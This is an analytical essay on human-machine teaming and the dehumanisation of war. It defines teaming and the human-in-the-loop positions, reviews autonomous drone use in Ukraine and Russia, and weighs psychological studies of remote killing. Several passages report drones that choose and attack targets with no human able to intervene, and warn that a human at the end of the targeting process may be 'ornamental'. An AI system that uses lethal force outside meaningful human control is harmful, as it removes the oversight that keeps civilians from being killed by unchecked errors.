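# Human-machine teaming and the dehumanisation of war

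## What human-machine teaming is, and three things "dehumanisation of war" can mean

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share the tasks of a mission over time. The machine can be an aircraft that flies beside a crewed jet, a ground robot, or software that picks out objects in surveillance footage. Armed forces want such teams partly because sensors now collect more data than staff officers can read, and partly because a lost drone is cheaper to replace than a lost tank and has no crew aboard. Critics fear that these teams will dehumanise war. "Dehumanisation of war" has at least three meanings, though, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

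### From tool to teammate

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide the design of future forces, describes teaming as the "effective integration" of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into fighting systems that outperform an opponent's. Its main illustration is a 2005 chess tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. Two amateurs with three computers won, beating grandmasters and entrants with more computing power. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed the result to the amateurs' skill in steering their machines. The ministry concluded that advantage in war will go to whoever combines people and machines best, who may not have the newest algorithm, but one chess tournament is weak evidence for that conclusion. The note covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks,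 and the ministry expected its assumptions to stop holding if machines came to match the whole range of human abilities.

In the ministry's account of a team, machines search, count and repeat tasks without tiring, while people supply context. Its example is a soldier in an urban assault who must judge whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked one up. The international-relations scholar Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that such lists, which engineers have drawn up since at least the 1970s, treat each side's strengths as fixed. Handing a task to a machine changes the person's job. Someone who used to search for targets now watches a machine search, and people are bad at staying alert while they watch.

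Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a review for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argue that the British definition fails to distinguish a machine teammate from a very good tool. For example, a soldier might fly a drone with image-recognition software and pass a target's position to an artillery unit, which destroys it. This fits the definition because it involves a human, a robot, some AI and effective integration, and by that standard almost any drone crew is a team. Rickli and colleagues adopt a more demanding definition from a 2023 review by Berretta and colleagues, under which the people and the AI systems have complementary abilities, depend on one another for a common goal, shift roles as the work goes on, communicate in both directions, and share intentions, a picture of the situation and trust.

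They then place real systems on a scale from tool to collaborator to teammate. A remotely piloted surveillance drone is a tool. Project Maven, the US programme whose software flags objects of interest in surveillance video, falls between tool and collaborator, because the software cannot take over a task from its human overseers or hand one back. The "loyal wingman", a highly autonomous uncrewed aircraft that works alongside a crewed one, is closer to a teammate. One such aircraft, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, flew with crewed aircraft under the control of onboard AI in October 2023. In February 2024 they judged that no system was yet a teammate, but they based this on the AI of the time, so it may not hold for newer systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it was building a network of AI agents to help commanders with battle management and targeting, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role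 For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story.

A human-factors expert whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed saw little point in the strict test, which holds machines to the standard of human teams, because machines are different in kind. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from a British and an American policy institute, sets a looser test, which requires a feedback loop between person and machine that changes the behaviour of both. An artillery piece fails this test because its crew can predict what it will do and it generates nothing they have to respond to. A drone that enters defended airspace under set rules of engagement and classifies targets by itself passes, because the operator's rules limit what it does and its classifications alter what the operator does next. The looser test is probably more useful for questions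 about dehumanisation, because a soldier can rely on a machine's advice, or grow attached to the machine, long before it shares anyone's intentions.

### The loop, and two kinds of mission

Human-machine teaming does not determine who decides to use force. People usually discuss that decision in terms of "the loop", the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. Bode describes three positions a person can have in the loop.

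When a human is in the loop, a person must authorise the use of force, either by considering a particular target or by choosing from a list. A drone pilot who studies a truck on a screen and then fires a missile at it is in the loop. When a human is on the loop, the system detects targets and fires by itself while a person supervises, perhaps with only a short time to veto. An example is a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles unless an officer stops it. When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the system. An example would be a munition that circles over a valley without a radio link and dives on whatever its software classes as a tank. Such a munition is an autonomous weapon, meaning that it selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

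Kaushal and colleagues insist that teaming differs from full autonomy, because people and machines in a team depend on each other. They allow that a team may have autonomous parts, and that teaming may lead to more autonomy. The limits of human attention favour more autonomy. In British trials in 2016, operators coped with four or five systems at once, provided that none of them demanded concentration. Flying a single drone through difficult terrain took up all of an operator's attention, so the other systems went unwatched. Yet the UK Ministry of Defence also cites trials in which operators controlled swarms of 80 or more aircraft, because the swarm appeared to them as one thing to steer. Operators who steer a swarm this way are hardly weighing what each aircraft does.

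A person can be in the loop and still contribute very little. Bode warns that a human placed at the end of the process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", because the choices that matter (which data to collect, how to label them, what to show the operator) were made earlier. Officials do not always use the term as Bode does. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure. The passages that Bloomberg saw define a human in the loop as one who "initiates actions", and describe an expected move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. An officer who approves a target nominated by software is in the loop in Bode's sense, but may not be under the doctrine's definition. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the strength of that assurance depends on which definition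 the official was using.

Missions can also be kinetic or non-kinetic. A kinetic mission uses physical force, such as a missile strike on a railway bridge. A non-kinetic mission seeks its effect without direct physical force, for example by breaking into the signalling network to stop the same trains. Non-kinetic missions can still kill, as an intrusion that cuts a hospital's power might. The British concept note includes cyber and information operations, as well as robots, among the fields for teaming. Bode points out that the debate about human control began with the last stage of targeting, when kinetic force is used. Its vocabulary still fits a missile better than an influence campaign, which may have no single moment of release.

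### Three meanings of "dehumanisation"

In psychology, perceptual dehumanisation means seeing other people as lacking human qualities. Nick Haslam argued in *Dehumanization* (2006) that it takes two forms because people have two ideas of what makes someone human.

In the animal-like form, a person denies others the refinement, self-control, moral sense and higher reasoning thought to set humans apart from animals, and sees them as beasts, typically with disgust or contempt. In the machine-like form, a person denies others qualities thought central to human nature, whether or not animals share them, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. The person then sees those others as inert, interchangeable objects or automata, typically with indifference.

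Haslam's evidence for the split came largely from people rating personality traits. How uniquely human they considered a trait was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how much they considered it part of human nature. These were not studies of soldiers, so the model provides useful terms for describing dehumanisation in war but doesn't show that it happens. Propaganda that draws the enemy as vermin is an example of the animal-like kind. The machine-like kind doesn't require hatred, so it is the more likely concern about someone who spends a shift watching grey shapes on a screen.

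Digital dehumanisation occurs when software that sorts or targets people treats each one as a set of data points, such as a location, a list of phone contacts and a score. This can happen without anyone holding any opinion of the people concerned. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, mostly discusses soldiers' attachment to machines, but notes that the "algorithmic processing of people" may dehumanise even where no such attachment exists. Card indexes reduced people to entries before computers did, but the entries can now feed directly into an attack. Whether this wrongs a person even when the software has identified a lawful target is a contested question about dignity.

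The third meaning, human withdrawal, is the removal of people from fighting and from decisions about force. The withdrawal from fighting is easy to see in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story about the US military's new Autonomous Warfare Command, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Remote attack lowers the risk to pilots and aircrews, but the soldiers being attacked are still exposed.

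Kaushal and colleagues expect states to use machines to spare their own people, but doubt that this will remove people from the battlefield. A state that overwhelms its opponent's machines will probably then attack the opponent's soldiers, or even civilians. A weaker side that cannot reach the operators in combat may attack them where they sleep, as Iraq did when it hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia with a missile in 1991. The machines also need people to repair and supply them. People's withdrawal from decisions is harder to measure than their withdrawal from the battlefield. In an unusually frank description for a defence ministry, the British concept note foresees a high ratio of machines to people and "proportionally fewer points of human consciousness within the system".

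A hypothetical case shows that the three can occur separately. An army holds a bridge outside a town, and at dusk a man walks towards it carrying a long, thin object that is in fact a fishing rod.

Suppose first that the sentry has spent months calling the townspeople rats. He has a rifle and no computer, and he shoots the man. The dehumanisation is entirely in how the sentry sees the man, because no software classified the man and a soldier on the spot chose to fire.

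In a different version of the case, software scores everyone near the bridge from their phone records and the way they walk, and it rates the man as a probable fighter. An officer at the bridge receives the alert, thinks the man looks like somebody's father, walks down and finds the rod. The software handles the man as data, but nobody sees him as less than human and nobody withdraws.

Or suppose the army pulls its soldiers out and leaves behind a gun that fires by itself, but only at incoming drones. The soldiers who left sympathise with the townspeople. Soldiers are no longer at the bridge and no longer decide when to fire, but when the man crosses with his rod, no software scores him and no one thinks less of him.

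In practice, the three may well reinforce one another, but drone crews suggest that one can occur without another. The crews have withdrawn from the fighting, yet they still seem to see their targets as people. Johnson cites evidence that pilots far from the battlefield often form deep emotional bonds with their targets, and that many suffer lasting mental-health problems like those caused by traditional combat.

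### Where the disagreement starts

People who argue about whether machines dehumanise war often mean different things by "dehumanise". The charge that machines will make war colder is mainly about perception. Johnson worries that soldiers distanced from the battlefield by technology will learn to see the enemy as inanimate objects, and that misplaced confidence in machines could lower the threshold for war. An older fear is political. Johnson quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who feared that robot soldiers would let "one man with a push button" destroy whomever he pleased. Rulers have always needed soldiers willing to obey, and replacing those soldiers with machines would remove that check. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants them banned.

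By contrast, the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote in 2009 that battlefield robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Johnson replies that calling software ethical credits it with moral reasoning it does not have. Several targeting experts made a more modest case to Bloomberg, saying that more AI could catch human mistakes, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. At the time, the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Johnson's objection does not apply to this use of AI, because checking a map requires no moral reasoning.

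Official doctrine instead starts from the premise that teaming keeps people in charge. In the British note, risk "will remain a human responsibility". The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises that AI in the field will be controllable, with clear lines of accountability through the chain of command. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 also holds commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use, but adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to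 hit, provided humans are confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend. Being in charge would then depend less on approving each strike than on having judged correctly beforehand that the system could be trusted.

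## Which combat tasks machines now perform

The war in Ukraine offers the fullest record of which combat tasks soldiers have handed to machines. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that drones make 95% of battlefield strikes there. That figure includes all drone strikes, whether a person or software chose the target. Software does much more of the work in some steps of a strike than in others. Suppose, for example, that a Russian supply truck is parked in a line of trees a few kilometres behind the front.

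### Finding and identifying

Software now helps soldiers find targets. Drones, satellites, microphones and civilians' reports give the Ukrainian military tens of terabytes of data a day, which its Delta system turns into a digital map of enemy positions that soldiers carry on phones and tablets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and arms makers. It describes software that ranks live drone feeds by how much is happening in them, so the feed from an empty field drops down the list. At the time, people still did most of the classifying and logging. Software had taken over much more of the work on intercepted Russian conversations. The founder of Griselda, who has a commercial interest in the claim, said the company's system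 saved 99% of the labour by transcribing the conversations and extracting names and places.

Microphones detect incoming drones and missiles. A station in the Zvook network costs about $500, detects a drone up to 4.8 km away and usually puts it on the Delta map within 12 seconds, with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Radar crews can therefore keep their sets off, and hidden from Russian attack, until the microphones pick something up. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, engineers need about a week to gather enough recordings to retrain the software. Image-recognition models also need new data as conditions change. The defence ministry's team first trained its models on footage from roadside cameras, but they became much less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine and most of the footage came from drones.

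The next task is to identify the truck. Automatic target recognition software, running on a small computer aboard the drone, detects an object, assigns it to a class and tracks it. According to CSIS, its range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. One Ukrainian module, the size of a bar of soap, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. Fog and snow degrade recognition, and both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys.

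Correctly labelling a vehicle as a truck doesn't show whether it is carrying shells or evacuees, and a civilian minivan may be full of soldiers. A soldier still has to work out what the vehicle is doing there. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman makes a similar point in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, where he says the software compares camera images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

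### Deciding, attacking and assessing

In the practice CSIS described, a person still decided whether to attack. Software that nominates targets for commanders, as in Gaza and Iran, influences this decision, but in Ukraine the person deciding is often a pilot watching a video feed. On long-range missions, several people share the decision. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that hits Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that a 15-to-20-page plan arrives before each mission, written by analysts the operator has never met.

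The attack has changed most. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, who steers by the picture from its camera, flies it by hand, finds a target such as a truck on the screen and locks on to it. Software then steers the final approach, a function Ukrainians call last-mile navigation. The pilot can still make small corrections while the radio link holds. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack without the pilot.

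CSIS reports that this technique raises the share of drones that hit from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These numbers come from interviews, not a controlled trial, and a "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius of the target, so a drone that hits may still miss the target's weak point. Both armies have adopted the technique on a large scale. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025 and on medium-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

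Russia's equivalent is the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. Basic homing software is standard. Once an operator has marked a moving shape that stands out from its background, the software follows it, but does not recognise it as a truck or tank.

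A person has chosen the target but may lose the chance to reconsider. If a bus pulls up beside the target truck in the last few seconds, the pilot may be able to steer away, but only if the link still works.

After a strike, drones supply footage and people use it to judge what the drone hit. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 4,073 Russian ground robots destroyed or disabled between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). Drones filmed every hit, and specialists at Brave1, the defence-technology cluster, checked the footage. This check requires a video link or a second drone, because a drone that attacks in radio silence sends nothing back.

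### Drones that select their own targets

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier with no human in the loop. The claim comes from one man, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, whose company supplied the technology. According to Glavcom's summary of the report, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a stretch of front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they attacked whatever their software recognised. Kokhanovskyy said anything they found in the area would die. The operators had no video and no way to intervene.

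No footage of the attack exists. The unit sent piloted drones afterwards and concluded from their images that the quadcopters had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test in person, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, and called it a trial that had not been extended. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with arms companies whether to relax the ban. The test may well have happened, but the public evidence is a developer's second-hand account.

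Wreckage provides better evidence about the Russian V2U, a small attack drone. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but had a computer that could run image-recognition software. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Its most alarming example is less convincing. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. An operator might have redirected them, since V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems.

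The most detailed public evidence concerns a strike on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. A Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. According to Ukrainian investigators cited by the Times, operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached its target.

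The investigators pointed out that the drone had no antenna for an operator's signals and flew in a group of about six that emitted no radio transmissions. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that AI guided the drone, because a drone can also fly a preset route. The onboard computer is stronger evidence. It was an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts found terrain images for navigation on it, along with code that they say showed which kinds of object the system had learned to attack.

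Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But the modules the reporters photographed came from two other drones, which had failed to explode. The wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up. There is little reason to doubt the deaths, or that Russia is flying drones with these computers and no antennas. The claim that software chose the target in this strike depends on how experts from one side of the war read the code. Even by their account, people chose the petrol station and left the software to choose which part of it to hit.

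Fedorov has said that Ukraine is running similar tests in Crimea with systems that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from them. The tests are hard to reconcile with the ministry's ban, unless it exempts trials.

### Ground robots and uncrewed wingmen

Ground robots do far more of the daily work of the war, with far less autonomy. Ukrainian units logged 7,511 robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The monthly figures in 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) add up to about 171,000 for the ten months. Most missions deliver ammunition, food and water through a strip near the front where Russian FPV drones have made ordinary vehicles too vulnerable. Others evacuate the wounded, lay or clear mines,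 or attack. Units earn points for each confirmed mission and spend them on equipment, so they have reason to log every trip.

Robots have also taken part in assaults without infantry. In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. According to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), President Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured a position by themselves, and National Guard troops cleared another near Kupiansk in the same way in early May. An assault without infantry can still depend on human operators. At Lyptsi, soldiers away from the battlefield made the decisions and steered every machine by remote control, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to work on autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

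Less is publicly known about teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, like those in the Valkyrie flights of 2023. According to Small Wars Journal, the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme builds legal and operational limits into its aircraft from the start. It gives software more freedom in sensing and coordination while people keep the decision to use force. These are the programme's intentions, and they are weak evidence of how a pilot would cope in combat. A pilot flying near the uncrewed aircraft has a shorter radio link to protect than an operator in a distant bunker, but must also fly their own jet.

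### Why armed forces delegate, and what they give up

Jamming is one of the main reasons armies delegate combat tasks to machines. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within 200 to 300 metres, where a pilot most needs control. A drone can also avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and gives off no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable's weight reduces how long the drone can fly and how much explosive it can carry.

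Satellite links also let crews control drones at longer range. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian crews launched several thousand American-made Hornet drones, which have ranges of up to 150 km. The drones rely on the Starlink satellite network, so the crews' control depends on SpaceX, the private company that runs it. In Interia's *Strach w Kijowie. Ukraińskie zdolności bojowe na łasce Muska*, an officer with the call sign Jura worries about what happens if Elon Musk or someone at SpaceX switches the network off.

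Speed is a good reason to delegate some combat tasks to machines, but not all of them. A remote pilot's video and commands can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit by hand. Letting software steer sacrifices little judgement, because the pilot has already chosen the truck. The risk to judgement is greater when software speeds up the choice of target. Kasapoğlu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, describes a war in which drones, combat data and human command have fused into a process that runs at machine speed. According to Small Wars Journal, such a pace leaves little room for judgement or for calming a crisis.

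Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found that the Ukrainian military regards taking them out of direct combat as a matter of survival. Autonomy reduces both the number of soldiers needed and the skill required of them. FPV pilots used to need extensive flying practice, but soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. After so little training, they may not know much about when the software is likely to fail.

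Armies are using more ground robots mainly to protect their own soldiers. Fedorov set a goal of having robots carry all front-line supplies. But both sides also target robots, and the Ukrainian defence ministry reckons that each Russian robot Ukraine destroys pushes Russia back towards using armoured vehicles or people. Ukraine's own losses presumably have the same effect, so robots protect soldiers only while replacements keep arriving and the radio links work.

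The last attraction is that one operator might run many machines. A robot-company commander told News Anyway that fewer soldiers can now coordinate systems that once needed more people, but gave no ratio. In 2025 CSIS found Ukrainian swarms only in small experiments. The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted a swarm since 2021 in which one operator designates targets and software divides up the work, but CSIS found no sign that anyone had fielded it.

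One operator can run many machines only if each needs little attention. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law wants pilots to do no more than launch a drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then fly there, bomb its target and return in complete radio silence, so the pilot would have no way of knowing if it made an error. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error on a solo flight of 200 km could make a drone a danger to friendly troops or civilians.

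## Whether killing at a distance makes killing easier

A common objection to remote weapons is that they make killing too easy. The argument has three steps. Distance and screens hide the victim from the person who kills. That person then stops applying their usual moral standards to the harm they cause, which psychologists call moral disengagement. As a result, they kill more readily, or kill people they would otherwise have spared. Any of these steps could fail. A drone's camera may show a victim in more detail than a rifle sight would, and a soldier who still applies their moral standards may fire because they believe it is right.

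The psychologist Albert Bandura applied the idea of moral disengagement to atrocities in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). In Bandura's account, people refrain from cruelty largely because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can escape this self-condemnation in eight ways. They can redescribe the act by tying it to a worthy cause, giving it a harmless name or comparing it with something worse. They can play down their own part by putting responsibility on whoever gave the order or spreading it across a group. They can ignore or distort the consequences. Or they can come to see the victim as less than human or as someone who brought the harm on themselves.

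Distance mainly makes the consequences of killing easier to ignore, because the suffering is out of sight. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates 20 km away doesn't see the people it hits. The other methods of quietening the conscience, such as appealing to a worthy cause, following orders or hating the enemy, work just as well at close range, even for a soldier with a bayonet. So if a drone pilot kills without qualms, the screen isn't necessarily the reason.

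### Experiments on remoteness

Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist in California, and his colleagues used ladybirds, which most people find cute or lucky, in place of human victims. The researchers showed 317 students a black box with a conveyor belt, which appeared to grind up any ladybird dropped into it. They then gave each student ten ladybirds in clear capsules and said to kill at least two and, if the student wished, all ten. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others worked from a different room, where they watched and heard the machine over a video link. Half of these remote students believed that the machine was in the same building, and half that it was on the other side of the country.

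In an experiment by Rutchick and his colleagues, students used a fake machine that they believed killed ladybirds. Students in the same room as the machine chose to kill fewer than students who used it remotely, even though the remote students had a live picture with sound. Showing people the harm therefore did not have the same effect as putting them beside it. Among the remote students, believing that the machine was across the country made no significant difference. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. If that holds for soldiers, a pilot in a cellar five kilometres behind the front and a pilot on another continent may feel about equally remote from their targets.

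The experiment doesn't establish why remoteness mattered. Students two feet from a grinder may have disliked the grinder more than they pitied the ladybirds. The experiment also leaves out most of what makes killing in war possible, such as training, orders, fear and loyalty to comrades, along with the laws meant to limit it. The students had no quarrel with the insects, which posed no threat. The result is some evidence that remoteness weakens a mild reluctance to kill something harmless, but it doesn't show whether remoteness has the same effect on soldiers, who have been trained to overcome their reluctance.

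Inflicting pain on someone for their own good is another possible stand-in for killing. *Making Decisions From a Distance*, by Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, used it to compare video calls with meetings in person. Volunteers advised a young woman, who was secretly working for the researchers, on two medical choices. In one, a painless treatment left a 20–25% chance that her condition would return, while another would almost certainly cure it but had to be done without anaesthetic. The researchers counted recommending the painful treatment as a sign of dehumanisation because they thought it showed little sensitivity to her pain.

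Overall, the video link made no difference to how often volunteers recommended the painful treatment. It did make a difference among those who define themselves through their relationships with others, of whom 44% recommended it in person and 91% by video. Among those who define themselves by their own achievements, the figures were 91% and 84%. But the researchers had dropped 28 of their 74 recruits for suspecting the set-up or failing an attention check. That left about a dozen people in each of the four groups, so a handful of choices could have produced the gap. Volunteers on video also rated the woman as no less human than those who met her in person did, and said they put more effort into weighing her situation. Recommending the painful treatment also seems an odd measure of dehumanisation, since a caring doctor might well do the same.

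### Does dehumanising people make them easier to harm?

Even if a screen leads its user to see people as less than human, the user may not kill them more readily. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) distinguishes two motives for harm. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator has no particular wish to hurt the victim but accepts the harm in pursuing another goal. In moral violence, the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves it. Someone who wants revenge wants a victim who can suffer and understand why, so seeing the victim as an object would defeat the purpose.

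They tested this in five studies of Americans recruited online, and defined dehumanisation narrowly, as denying that someone can plan, feel pain, love or hate. In a study of drone strikes with 101 participants, some rated their approval of strikes that kill Iraqi civilians as collateral damage, and others rated their approval of strikes that kill Islamic State terrorists. Those who saw less humanity in the civilians approved more of the strikes that killed them. The correlation between perceived humanity and approval was −0.34, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. For the terrorists there was no significant relation. In another study, of 187 people, seeing less humanity in the victims similarly went with greater approval of sweatshop labour and animal experiments, but not of executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers.

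Correlations don't show which came first, so Rai and colleagues asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive $2 million, while others would be punishing the stranger for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. Half the participants read that the stranger was John, 29, ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure. The rest read only that he was a man. The bare description raised willingness from 3.90 to 4.64 on a seven-point scale when the motive was money, but made no difference when the motive was punishment. This is the weakest part of the case, because the contrast between the two motives fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

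The remaining studies tested the reverse effect, whether imagining harm to someone changes how human that person seems. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated the stranger as less human than people who imagined no harm. Those who imagined doing it to punish an evil stranger did not rate the stranger as less human. When the evil stranger was asleep, imagining the punishment made people rate the stranger as more human. The replication atlas in FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* lists one replication of this research, a successful one from 2024.

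The pin and the imaginary thumb are even further from combat than the ladybird, because nobody had to do anything, but the distinction is still useful. Soldiers who believe they are defending their country from an invader are close to the moral case, so a screen that shows the invader as a grey smudge may add little to their willingness to kill him. The bigger danger would be to people near him, such as a farmer on the road beside a supply truck. An officer who doesn't want to kill the farmer may still accept the farmer's death to destroy the truck, and would probably do so more easily if the screen shows the farmer as a smudge too.

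Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) think that dehumanisation also matters for moral violence. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, they combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants and found a correlation of 0.35 between dehumanising a group and supporting violence against it. Dislike of the group was more weakly linked to support for violence, and that link vanished once they took dehumanisation into account. The link with dehumanisation was strongest when the targets were wartime enemies or people who had broken moral norms, the kind of case in which Rai and colleagues found no link. Landry and colleagues suggest that people who see a group as irredeemably depraved may come to regard violence against it as a duty.

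Part of this disagreement is about measurement. Many of the studies that Landry and colleagues combined asked people to place a group on a drawing of apes evolving into humans, or to say whether its members were like vermin. Someone who calls the enemy rats while knowing that they feel pain and make plans would count as dehumanising them in one paper but not in the other, so both findings may be right. Open, hateful dehumanisation does seem to go with support for violence against enemies, but it doesn't depend on a screen, since the sentry at the bridge who called the townspeople rats had only a rifle.

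Nearly all of this research also measures what people say they would support. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, points to a lack of empirical evidence linking dehumanisation to the violence itself, even in genocide, where accounts of dehumanisation are common.

### What drone crews see and feel

The first step of the argument looks doubtful for crews who fly large surveillance drones such as the Reaper. Their screens show them details of people's lives and deaths that a bomber pilot who releases a weapon from high altitude and turns for home does not see. Brandon Bryant, a US airman quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, watched suspected insurgents drink tea with friends and play with their children. After one strike, he watched on an infrared camera as a man died slowly and his body faded to the colour of the ground. Some crews keep the drone overhead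 and watch the funeral.

Johnson's evidence of pilots' attachment and distress comes from experiences like these. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, he concludes from this evidence that drone warfare "has not dehumanised warfare in the way people expected", and that the argument against autonomous weapons based on their lack of emotion is "empirically flawed".

Health records give a less dramatic picture than Johnson's account. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 drone pilots who served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. According to Time, the drone pilots' raw rate of mental-health problems was 60% higher, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier problems. Psychiatric News (2013) reported that, before any adjustment, both groups had lower rates than the Air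 Force as a whole. Only three drone pilots had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Kieffer and Stahlman, who used records up to 2019, also found that both kinds of pilot had a lower risk of mental-health problems than people in other Air Force jobs.

These records probably miss some cases, because a diagnosis can ground a pilot, which gives pilots a reason to hide symptoms. In a chapter on responsibility in teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) cites a 2019 Air Force study in which 6.15% of drone pilots had PTSD, a far higher share than three in 709. Devitt adds that most drone pilots suffer neither PTSD nor moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, or failed to prevent, something one believes is wrong. A PTSD diagnosis does not cover every kind of distress. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026),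 a review by Chinese military doctors, reports that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and brood more afterwards than crews who only watch, though it describes some of this evidence as preliminary.

Even if Johnson is right about the distress, it doesn't show that restraint survived. A crew might watch a man for a week, kill him on order and then sleep badly for a year. Their bad sleep suggests that they saw him as a human being, but it doesn't show whether they were slower to fire than an infantry patrol would have been, or less willing to risk killing his neighbours. Equally, a pilot who sleeps soundly may have refused every doubtful shot. Medical records don't contain the evidence needed to tell whether distance weakened restraint, so researchers would have to compare decisions. They could count how often drone crews and soldiers on the ground called off an attack in similar situations,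 and how many bystanders each was prepared to endanger.

### Ukraine's pilots

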